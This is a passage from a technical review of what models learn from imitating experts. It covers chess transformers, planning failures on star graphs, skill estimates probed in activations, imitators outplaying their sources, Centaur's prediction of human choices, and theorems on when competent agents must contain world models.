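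The largest model achieved a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, it compared with others as follows:

| Program | Searches while playing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, using only its move probabilities | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
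| Leela, using only its estimates of winning | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to label the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. A network can therefore learn much of what a search would conclude and apply it to new positions without running the search. But the table also shows Stockfish 412 points ahead of the transformer trained on its output, and under the rating formula a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Leela gained 440 points when search was added to its estimates of winning, so any look-ahead inside its network does not replace actual search.

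Stored judgments can also leave out how to carry out a plan. Ruoss and colleagues divided the chance of winning into 128 ranges, so a checkmate in three moves and one in five both fell into the top range. The transformer sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and could draw or even lose. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all five looked almost certain to win. The rating of 2895 against humans therefore includes some help from search in nearly won games.

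The model also played worse from unfamiliar positions. A smaller version, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions.

Most records of experts contain only the moves they chose, and models trained on moves alone may play worse than models trained on evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small models on 40 million examples each. One learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each move, another its evaluation of each position, and the third only its best move. The first two were about 250 rating points stronger than the third. The researchers suspect this is because the best move alone doesn't show whether the alternatives were nearly as good or lost immediately. Leela's training target keeps some of this information by recording how the search divided its visits among the moves.

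### Following a path without choosing it

In some tasks, next-step prediction fails to teach planning even when planning would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple one in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A graph has a start node in the center and several arms leading out. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

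Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each, the start is node 7, the goal is node 20, and the correct path is 7, 3, 12, 9, 20. In training, the model always reads the correct path so far before it predicts the next node. To predict 12, it only needs to find the connection that leads outward from 3. The same rule gives 9 and 20. Only the first step, from 7 to 3, requires the model to consider where the path is going, because only one of the five connections out of 7 leads to the goal.

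A model that has learned only to follow connections must guess the first step:

chance of a correct path = 1/5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 20%

accuracy per step on recorded paths = (1/5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 80%

The second figure makes the model look fairly competent, but the model picks the wrong arm four times out of five and then follows it without error to the wrong endpoint.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs. One was a large GPT-2 that had already learned from text. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, which means they had memorized the first steps. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than chance, finding the right path about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers placed a network on a random arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize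 geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level results on graphs of several sizes.

The objective does reward choosing the right arm. Guessing among five arms gives an expected loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, while a model that had found the right arm would have a loss of zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the difficulty is in learning how to find it. The simplest solution is to trace the path back from 20 to 9, then to 12, then to 3. If the network could learn each of these lookups in ten different ways, there would be 1,000 combinations, and probably only the correct one would improve its prediction of the first step. The network could have learned the lookups one at a time from the later steps, but it already predicts those steps perfectly by following connections, so it learns nothing more from them.

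An experiment with reversed paths supports this explanation. When the researchers had networks write the path backward from the goal, each step required only one lookup, and even networks that started from random parameters learned the task.

### Changes to training that make the choice learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path during training, so the networks had to predict every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks couldn't even fit the training data.

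Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several gentler changes that work on small graphs, and most of them keep next-step prediction:

- hiding or replacing only some of the earlier nodes in the path
- choosing the goal from anywhere on an arm, not only its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees, then testing on the original graphs

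Frydenlund argues that these changes help because they give the network easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is two steps from the start, the network needs only one lookup to find the first step, and it can then progress to longer arms. The shortcut of following connections is still available when arm lengths vary, so removing it is not essential.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, networks first had to write down the first and last nodes of each arm as a pair. They could often identify one node of a pair but not the other, even though they no longer had a choice to make. The hard part seems to be tracing an arm from one end to the other. Still, a planner has to trace the consequences of a choice, so the failure remains relevant. None of the methods scaled well to more or longer arms, and the experiments had at most five arms and 15 nodes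 per path. Frydenlund had also made the task easier in other ways, such as generating new graphs throughout training. Without these changes, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

Records of chess games probably already contain the easier versions. After the knight sacrifice on g6 and Black's capture, the next position is a complete problem with a one-move solution, and no simple rule based on the earlier moves predicts that solution. A network can learn to recognize checkmate in one move, and then positions that lead to it. This may partly explain why Leela's network learned some look-ahead while networks trained on star graphs learned none.

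Other solutions give the network information about later steps. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a node from later in the path into the training text as a subgoal. On graphs with two long arms, a model trained this way could complete the task by generating its own subgoals.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict several future nodes at once, but used only the next-node prediction during testing. On graphs with two arms, predicting one extra node raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. In a small two-layer version, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node that leads to it, so the network had learned to work backward. Multi-token prediction also helped on some harder problems. On one that requires assigning true or false to variables to satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy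 rose from 10.4% with ordinary next-step prediction to 87.5% when the model learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On another, which requires combining numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Training a model to predict further ahead can make it worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* compared three methods that add predictions of later tokens and found a significant decline with all of them.

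In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary next-step prediction did better on trees where the path branched at every node, so following connections was not enough at any step. Accuracy improved with more data and larger networks, although predicting extra nodes still helped in most settings. City routes are more like these trees than like star graphs, since a driver has a choice at most corners. The shortest-path model in the Manhattan study chose well on ordinary trips, but it also had the advantage of a map that never changed.

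Writing sometimes requires a little planning too. A writer who chooses "an" over "a" has usually settled on the next word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether language models do something similar, and found that larger models do it more often. When forced to continue from the wrong article, the best models still produced the planned word 30% to 40% of the time, even though it was no longer grammatical.

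## What actions reveal about an expert's skill and goals

Two players in the same position may choose different moves because one is more skilled or because they want different things. A list of their moves can contain evidence of both their skill and their goals, even though it doesn't record either one.

### An estimate of the players' skill

Suppose that half the games in a training set are between strong players and half are between weak ones. In a certain position, strong players sacrifice a knight 80% of the time and weak players 10% of the time. A model that ignores who is playing can do no better than predict 45%, with an average loss of 0.99 bits. If the earlier moves show which kind of player it is, a model that uses them can predict 80% or 10% as appropriate, with an average loss of only 0.60 bits. When the evidence is less clear, the best prediction is a weighted average:

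P(move | game so far) = Σ P(skill | game so far) × P(move | position, skill)

Because the sum runs over levels of skill, estimating skill helps a model predict games among players of mixed ability, but it would not help if all the players were equally strong.

Karvonen looked for such an estimate in the chess model that represented the board. The model had received only the moves, but Lichess also records the players' ratings. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This test was easier because it left out everyone in between. When a probe estimated the exact rating, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

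Karvonen then tested whether the model uses the estimate. The average activations from 2,000 games by low-rated players, subtracted from the average for 2,000 games by high-rated players, gave a "skill vector". Karvonen added this vector to the model's activations or subtracted it, then had the model play the weakest setting of Stockfish. These are its win rates, with a draw counting as half a win:

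| Start of the game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence, because many kinds of damage to a network would make it play worse. The large gain after random moves is harder to explain as damage. It fits Karvonen's suggestion that the model predicts weak play after a random opening, as does the skill probe's classification of 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. But the edit recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the model was probably also worse at handling unfamiliar positions.

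By learning to predict moves, the model had learned something about the players as well as the board. But an estimate of skill only summarizes how well someone plays, and doesn't include what makes a strong player's moves good.

### Outplaying everyone in the training data

A model can even play better than all the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. (This is a different team from the one that built Allie.) They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable moves. At temperature τ, the model chooses each move with a probability proportional to

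p(move)^(1/τ)

where p is its original prediction. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its predictions unchanged, and near 0 it almost always plays its top-ranked move. Near 0, the first two networks both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed its limit of 1500.

If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot outscore the best player on average. Each of its moves is equivalent to one from a player chosen at random, so its average score on those moves is the average of the players' scores.

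Low temperature works differently because it turns the predictions into a majority vote. Suppose that three players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favorite mistake, which is different for each player. Together, they choose the good move 40% of the time and each mistake 20% of the time, so the good move is the most common. If all three had the same favorite mistake, it would make up 60% of their moves. A perfect predictor would then find the good move this often:

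| Temperature | Different mistakes | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature therefore removes errors that differ between people but makes shared errors more frequent. When errors differ, the gain in accuracy can be large. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text by 100 simulated writers, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

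Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still do better than any of its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because most answers to legal questions, for example, then come from lawyers. It might also combine facts that no single writer knew all of.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the third chess network failed to improve because its training data was less varied. The games with the 1500 limit did contain a slightly narrower range of moves in common positions. But the network's size may also have mattered, since the other two networks stopped at about the same level. Karvonen's model, which also had 50 million parameters, trained on games with an average rating of 1690. It won about 70% of its games against an opponent rated roughly 1300, which corresponds to a rating of about 1450. The comparison is rough because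 the rating scales differ.

Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that the vote removes many of those blunders.

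A model can outplay the players it imitates without learning the reasons for their moves. In the example of three players, a table that counted their moves would be enough to outplay all of them. In real chess, most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so a table would not be enough and the network has to generalize from similar positions. It must have learned something about which moves suit which positions, but its higher rating does not show that it learned why. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

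### The same behavior with opposite goals

Goals are harder to recover than skill. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what people want from what they do, usually by assuming that people choose nearly the best actions for their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption.

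They describe a person by two things. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how well it serves the person's goals. A planner p turns those goals into behavior, and includes all the person's abilities and biases. The resulting behavior is

π = p(R)

An observer who knows a person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, can predict that person perfectly. But π is compatible with any reward function, because a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior, could ignore the reward function and always output π.

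A more troubling case reverses both parts. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose that a chess player chooses the worst available move in every position. One explanation is that the player wants to lose and is very good at it. Another is that the player wants to win but has a method that always picks the worst move. In a position with three legal moves, the two goals give these scores:

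| Move | Result | Score if the goal is to win | Score if the goal is to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win | 1 | −1 |
| B | Draw | 0 | 0 |
| C | Loss | −1 | 1 |

A player who wants to lose and picks the move that scores highest for that goal chooses C, as does a player who wants to win but picks the move that scores lowest for that goal. Recording more games doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because they predict the same move in every position.

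The second explanation is about as simple as the first, so complexity is not a good reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both adds only a few symbols to that program.

The simplest explanations are no better. One is that the person has no goals and just behaves this way. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it would have to specify each of the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

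The explanation without goals is also a fair description of what next-step prediction requires, since a model can reach the lowest possible loss just by computing π.

### Assumptions and other evidence that narrow the choice

Most people would suspect a player who always finds the worst move of losing on purpose, because avoiding every good move takes skill. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that weak players fail by making many mistakes while still stumbling on some good moves.

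A common version of the assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but with some randomness:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × score), with β greater than 0

In the example above, with β = 1, a player who wants to win chooses C about 9% of the time, and a player who wants to lose chooses it about 67% of the time. Each choice of C therefore multiplies the odds that the player wants to lose by about 7.4, and three in a row multiply them by about 400. But this inference depends on assuming that β is positive, because a player with β = −1 who wanted to win would also choose C 67% of the time.

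The assumption also fails when people repeat the same mistake. A beginner who falls into the same trap in every game would seem to want to fall into it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human biases are often systematic.

They also note that people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation alone. A language model might pick up many of these assumptions from novels, court reports and gossip, in which people explain each other's motives. It would then learn from explanations of behavior as well as the behavior itself, whereas a model trained only on chess moves has no explanations to learn from.

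Another reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which goal she had. A program written to win money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while one written to flatter Bob would estimate it from his behavior and call if it was below half.

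Inspecting a program's variables helps only if the observer knows what they stand for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain or a neural network. It would also help to see how Alice behaved on another occasion, when she knew Bob's cards, or to learn that the losing chess player had bet on the opponent. But the bet is evidence of wanting to lose only if one assumes that people usually bet to make money.

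### Millions of choices from psychology experiments

Centaur is a much larger test of what a model can learn from human choices. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. They made Centaur by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict these choices. Because the people were ordinary study participants rather than experts, Centaur is evidence about whether a model can learn how people choose but doesn't test whether it can learn expertise. Most of the participants also came from rich Western countries.

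Binz and colleagues compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. These are the average losses in nats, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three uncertain options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
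| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for a loss of 0.56. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The training data included tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the three-option test was new but not very different from the training data. The logical reasoning test was more different, but there was no psychologists' model to compare Centaur with. Centaur also predicted choices well in six other kinds of experiment absent from its training data.

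### Tests with missing or misleading instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's performance depends on information about the task. They took the four tasks on which it had performed best and either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer "J", or removed all the text except the participant's choices.

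Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of them when it received only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it did significantly better on every task with the original text.

The misleading instruction is a doubtful test of a model trained to predict people. The participants never received it, and the rest of the text shows them giving other answers, so a good predictor should ignore it. When the instructions are removed, a model could often still work out the task from what participants saw and the results of their choices. The test with choices alone is more damaging because it suggests that, on some tasks, the psychologists' models predict less accurately than one that uses only patterns in the answers, such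 as a tendency to repeat the last one.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports a similar result. Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when the text omitted the task, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when the text omitted participants' earlier choices. Those choices can reveal a participant's strategy, as chess moves reveal skill, so using them is a shortcut only when the model uses them instead of the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the tests covered too few tasks to refute the Centaur program, but were enough to "shift the burden of proof".

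A broader test found much less reliance on past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller language models on the same data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained:

share retained = (ln k − loss with parts removed) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

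Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the loss from giving them all equal probability. The averages for eight models were:

| Text the model received | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with vague words in place of what participants saw and the results | −12% |
| Choices and a list of possible answers | −26% |

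Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend mostly on what participants saw and were told, not on their past choices or the layout of the text. That is probably right, but the negative scores reflect both the missing information and the models' trouble with unfamiliar text. A model that only lacked information could guess evenly and score 0%. These models scored below that because they made confident wrong predictions on a kind of text they had never trained on.

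The order of earlier trials also affected the models' predictions mainly when it mattered to the task. Shuffling earlier trials hardly changed the predictions when people judged unrelated sets of objects, but it did change them when each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

The 14 models trained on human choices were much less successful on 18 experiments outside the training data. Only 3 of them beat the best language model without that training, although all 14 had done so on familiar experiments. Size mattered little on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but larger models were clearly better on new ones.

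### Acting like a participant and explaining one

As with the driving models, accurate predictions of recorded choices don't guarantee humanlike behavior when the model acts alone. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur make its own choices in a two-option gambling task. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur acted alone in a card-sorting test, it stuck to outdated rules and lost track of correct ones considerably more often than people did. Centaur also failed to reproduce some of the patterns the experiments were designed to measure, including in the gambling task.

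Critics also object that even perfect predictions would explain nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. Oh and Gobet largely agree, and they recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories leave unexplained.

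Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in roughly this way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's opinion to break ties. Centaur fit the choices better than this rule did, scoring 72.5 against 181.7 on a measure where lower is better.

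The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favored it. A new model that took a weighted average of the two considerations scored 71.7. It fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was simple enough to understand. The researchers used Centaur's predictions to find where the rule failed, but they still had to find a better explanation.

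This approach depends on the predictor being right about the people being studied. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories discovered from Centaur's simulated choices could also apply to people, but in a task close to Centaur's training data. The paper recommends using human participants for tasks further from that data.

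## What theorems say a competent agent must have learned

Experiments on Othello-GPT or Centaur can show what those models learned, but not what every successful system must learn. Some theorems address this more general question by showing what information an agent's choices must contain, given how well it performs and regardless of its design or training. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls them selection theorems because they describe the properties agents must have if they are selected for their performance.

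In a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* describes the standard example, a thermostat that responds to random changes in the outside temperature.

According to *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the theorem proves much less than this claim suggests. It shows only that one of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as the model. If a room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect on it, the best thermostat leaves the heater at one setting all year. Because this response is the same for every outside temperature, it would count as a model of the weather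 even though it contains no information about it.

*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* describes the good regulator theorem as correct but trivial. John Wentworth, who has published a stronger version of the theorem, wrote that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Newer theorems exclude trivial policies by requiring an agent to succeed under many conditions or at many goals.

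### Adapting to changes in the world

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a set of variables connected by a causal graph. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing one variable, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

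They prove that if an agent has no regret after any such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities in it. If the regret is small, the decisions determine an approximate version. This version may leave out weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose a driver can take the main road or a side street. The side street is five minutes faster, unless a garbage truck is blocking it, in which case it is five minutes slower. The truck comes on one weekday in five, whatever people do with their trash cans. One morning someone puts out every can on the street and tells the driver about it. The driver should still take the side street, because the chance of a truck is still 20%.

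Now suppose this person also sends a truck with probability r, and tells the driver that too. The total chance of a truck is

r + (1 − r) × 0.2

The side street is the better choice when this probability is below one-half, and the main road is better when it is above. The two choices are equally good at r = 0.375. An observer who knows how much time each choice gains or loses can therefore calculate P(truck | do(cans out)) = 0.2 from the value of r at which the driver switches.

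The observer can repeat this with all the cans taken indoors. The driver again switches at 0.375, so the cans have no effect on the truck. A driver who relied on the usual connection between cans and trucks would have avoided the side street as soon as the cans appeared, and lost an average of three minutes.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can find the best decision after any of these changes, and an approximate model is enough for low regret. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor has to account for its effects on diseases and symptoms without first trying random decisions on the patients.

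The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is true of labeling an image, but not of driving a car or playing chess. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension in 2025.
- The agent does well after interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of interventions.
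- The agent knows what has changed. This makes the theorem stronger, because adapting to unknown changes is at least as hard.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. An exception would be one in which some variable changes the spread of the results but not their average, because an agent that optimizes only the average can ignore that variable.

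### Pursuing many goals in one world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, conclude that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned a model of its world. In their setting, the world stays the same while the goals change, and the agent's actions affect what happens next, as in a game. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently without representing it internally.

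The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one and eventually reach any other. Its rules are the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), meaning the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a series of parts that the agent must achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also offer a choice between several such series. The theorem assumes that for every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

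|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

This proof also relies on a switch. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent first rings a bell or lights a lamp, then pulls the lever 25 times. It succeeds if it rang the bell and the door opens at most k times, or if it lit the lamp and the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most 6 openings is about 34%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 51%. The best agent therefore lights the lamp when k is 6 and rings the bell when k is 7. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/25, or 0.28, for the door's chance of opening. An observer can get this estimate from the agent's first action at each k, without seeing it pull the lever.

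Each pull adds two parts to the goal, the action and its result, and the opening choice adds one more, so 25 pulls make 51 parts. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with no failures (δ = 0), the maximum error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With 5,001 parts, it is √(0.5/5,000) = 0.01. "No failures" means only that the agent does as well as the best possible agent, since chance may still defeat both. The maximum errors for worse agents are:

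| Parts in the longest goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must still have learned a lot about the world if it can do so on very long goals. But it may know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error with 51-part goals and no failures is about 0.006, six times the probability.

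Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method's estimates were still more accurate for agents that did well on average at longer goals, and the error shrank at about the rate the theorem gives. The theorem's premise therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in small worlds.

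The result does not apply to agents that only have to achieve goals with their very next action. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, we can't infer anything from its choices about the size of any single transition probability. For example, an agent that wants a door open right away needs to know which of several levers is most likely to open it, but not whether the chance is 30% or 90%.

### Randomized choices, hidden states and memory

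The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never chooses at random. An agent that chose between the bell and the lamp by tossing a coin would reveal nothing about the lever, but would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires a failure rate below one-half, and proves that an observer can then recover the transition probabilities from a randomized agent, though less accurately.

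Simpler goals are also enough, at least for an agent that doesn't randomize. Suppose the best agent would rather aim for three failed attempts in a row to open the door than for one successful attempt, but would rather aim for one success than for four failures in a row. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then p is less than (1 − p)³ but more than (1 − p)⁴, so it is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

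Cifuentes's result holds even if the agent cannot tell any of the states apart. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. There is no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can act at random and will eventually pull the lever often enough. Only the first choice requires the knowledge that the theorem says the agent must have. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

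Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret over a chosen set of tasks. For agents that cannot observe the full state, the tasks are bets on what they will observe after certain actions. Suppose an event has a probability of 80%. Always betting on it succeeds 80% of the time, and always betting against it succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret as a share of the best result is

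w × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75w

An average regret of 3% on such bets therefore means that the agent bets wrongly only 4% of the time. Low regret on nearly even bets reveals much less, because a wrong bet adds almost no regret. A simple bet also shows only whether the agent treats the event as more or less likely than not. To recover the probability the agent assigns, an observer has to offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different chances of winning.

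The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has a probability of 80% after one and 20% after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way, and its average regret is 37.5% however it bets. To do better, it has to remember something that distinguishes the histories. An ideal predictor has to distinguish predictive states for a similar reason. But an agent only has to make the distinctions that matter for its tasks, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that it must make others.

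Yamin and colleagues study agents that move between different worlds without being told which one they are in. A person who drives in both Britain and France may come to two roundabouts that look identical but must be entered in opposite directions, so the driver has to remember which country they are in. The paper proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both worlds must likewise remember which one it is in, if success in each requires passing through the same state but taking incompatible actions there.

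In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can approximately decode the effects of actions from such an agent's memory. The theorem assumes that the memory is already good enough to predict how well each action would do on a range of one-step test goals. These predicted values are averages over what could happen next, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

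Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the requirement that an agent do well at every goal. They prove that a less than optimal agent with no memory and no randomness cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get longer, because small flaws compound. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best agent to succeed at some step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of the best agent's, or less than 1%.

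Lu and colleagues instead consider one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An online shopping agent might model logging in and checking out accurately but be wrong about pages it never needs. For a transition that passes their test, the maximum error with no failures is 1/(2(n + 1)), which shrinks faster than the earlier bound as n grows. But the test takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent has learned but can't use the agent to discover probabilities we don't already know.

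### Interventions and counterfactuals

These theorems require different kinds of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt's agent must know the effects of intervening on any variable that affects its utility. The agent in the 2025 theorem needs to know only the effects of its own actions. Nayebi also treats an action as an intervention, so the transition probabilities have the form P(next state | state, do(action)).

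The probabilities of what follows each of an agent's actions generally do not show which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Suppose trash cans and a garbage truck appear in the same time step. An agent in a fixed world needs to know how often they appear together after each of its actions, but it doesn't need to know whether the cans bring the truck unless someone else might start moving the cans. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

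None of the theorems guarantees knowledge of counterfactuals. Suppose two levers each open a door half the time. In one world, a hidden coin toss decides whether both levers will work or neither will. In another, the toss decides which one of them will work. If the agent pulls the left lever and the door opens, the right lever would also have opened it in the first world but not in the second. The transition probabilities are one-half in both worlds, so an agent can achieve every goal equally well without knowing what the right lever would have done. Nayebi proves that, because of such cases, counterfactuals cannot in general be recovered from transition probabilities.

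The problem disappears if an action in a given state always has the same result. In chess, the rules determine what position a different move would have produced, but not how the opponent would have replied.

### What follows for imitators

All of these theorems assume that the agent performs successfully, and low log loss on one body of expert data does not establish that it does. The transformer trained on shortest paths through Manhattan failed to meet this assumption because it handled detours poorly. The driving models that copied the driver's last action also failed to meet it. Even a perfect predictor may not meet it, as in the example of the prize and the frog.

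Richens and Everitt's theorem can even be a reason to doubt that imitators will adapt reliably. If reliable adaptation requires learning the causal graph, no training method can guarantee such adaptation from data that fit several different graphs. More records of ordinary trash collection would not help, but a record of someone moving the cans at random might. The theorem is therefore a reason to include interventions in the training data, as in the recordings of experts who ran experiments.

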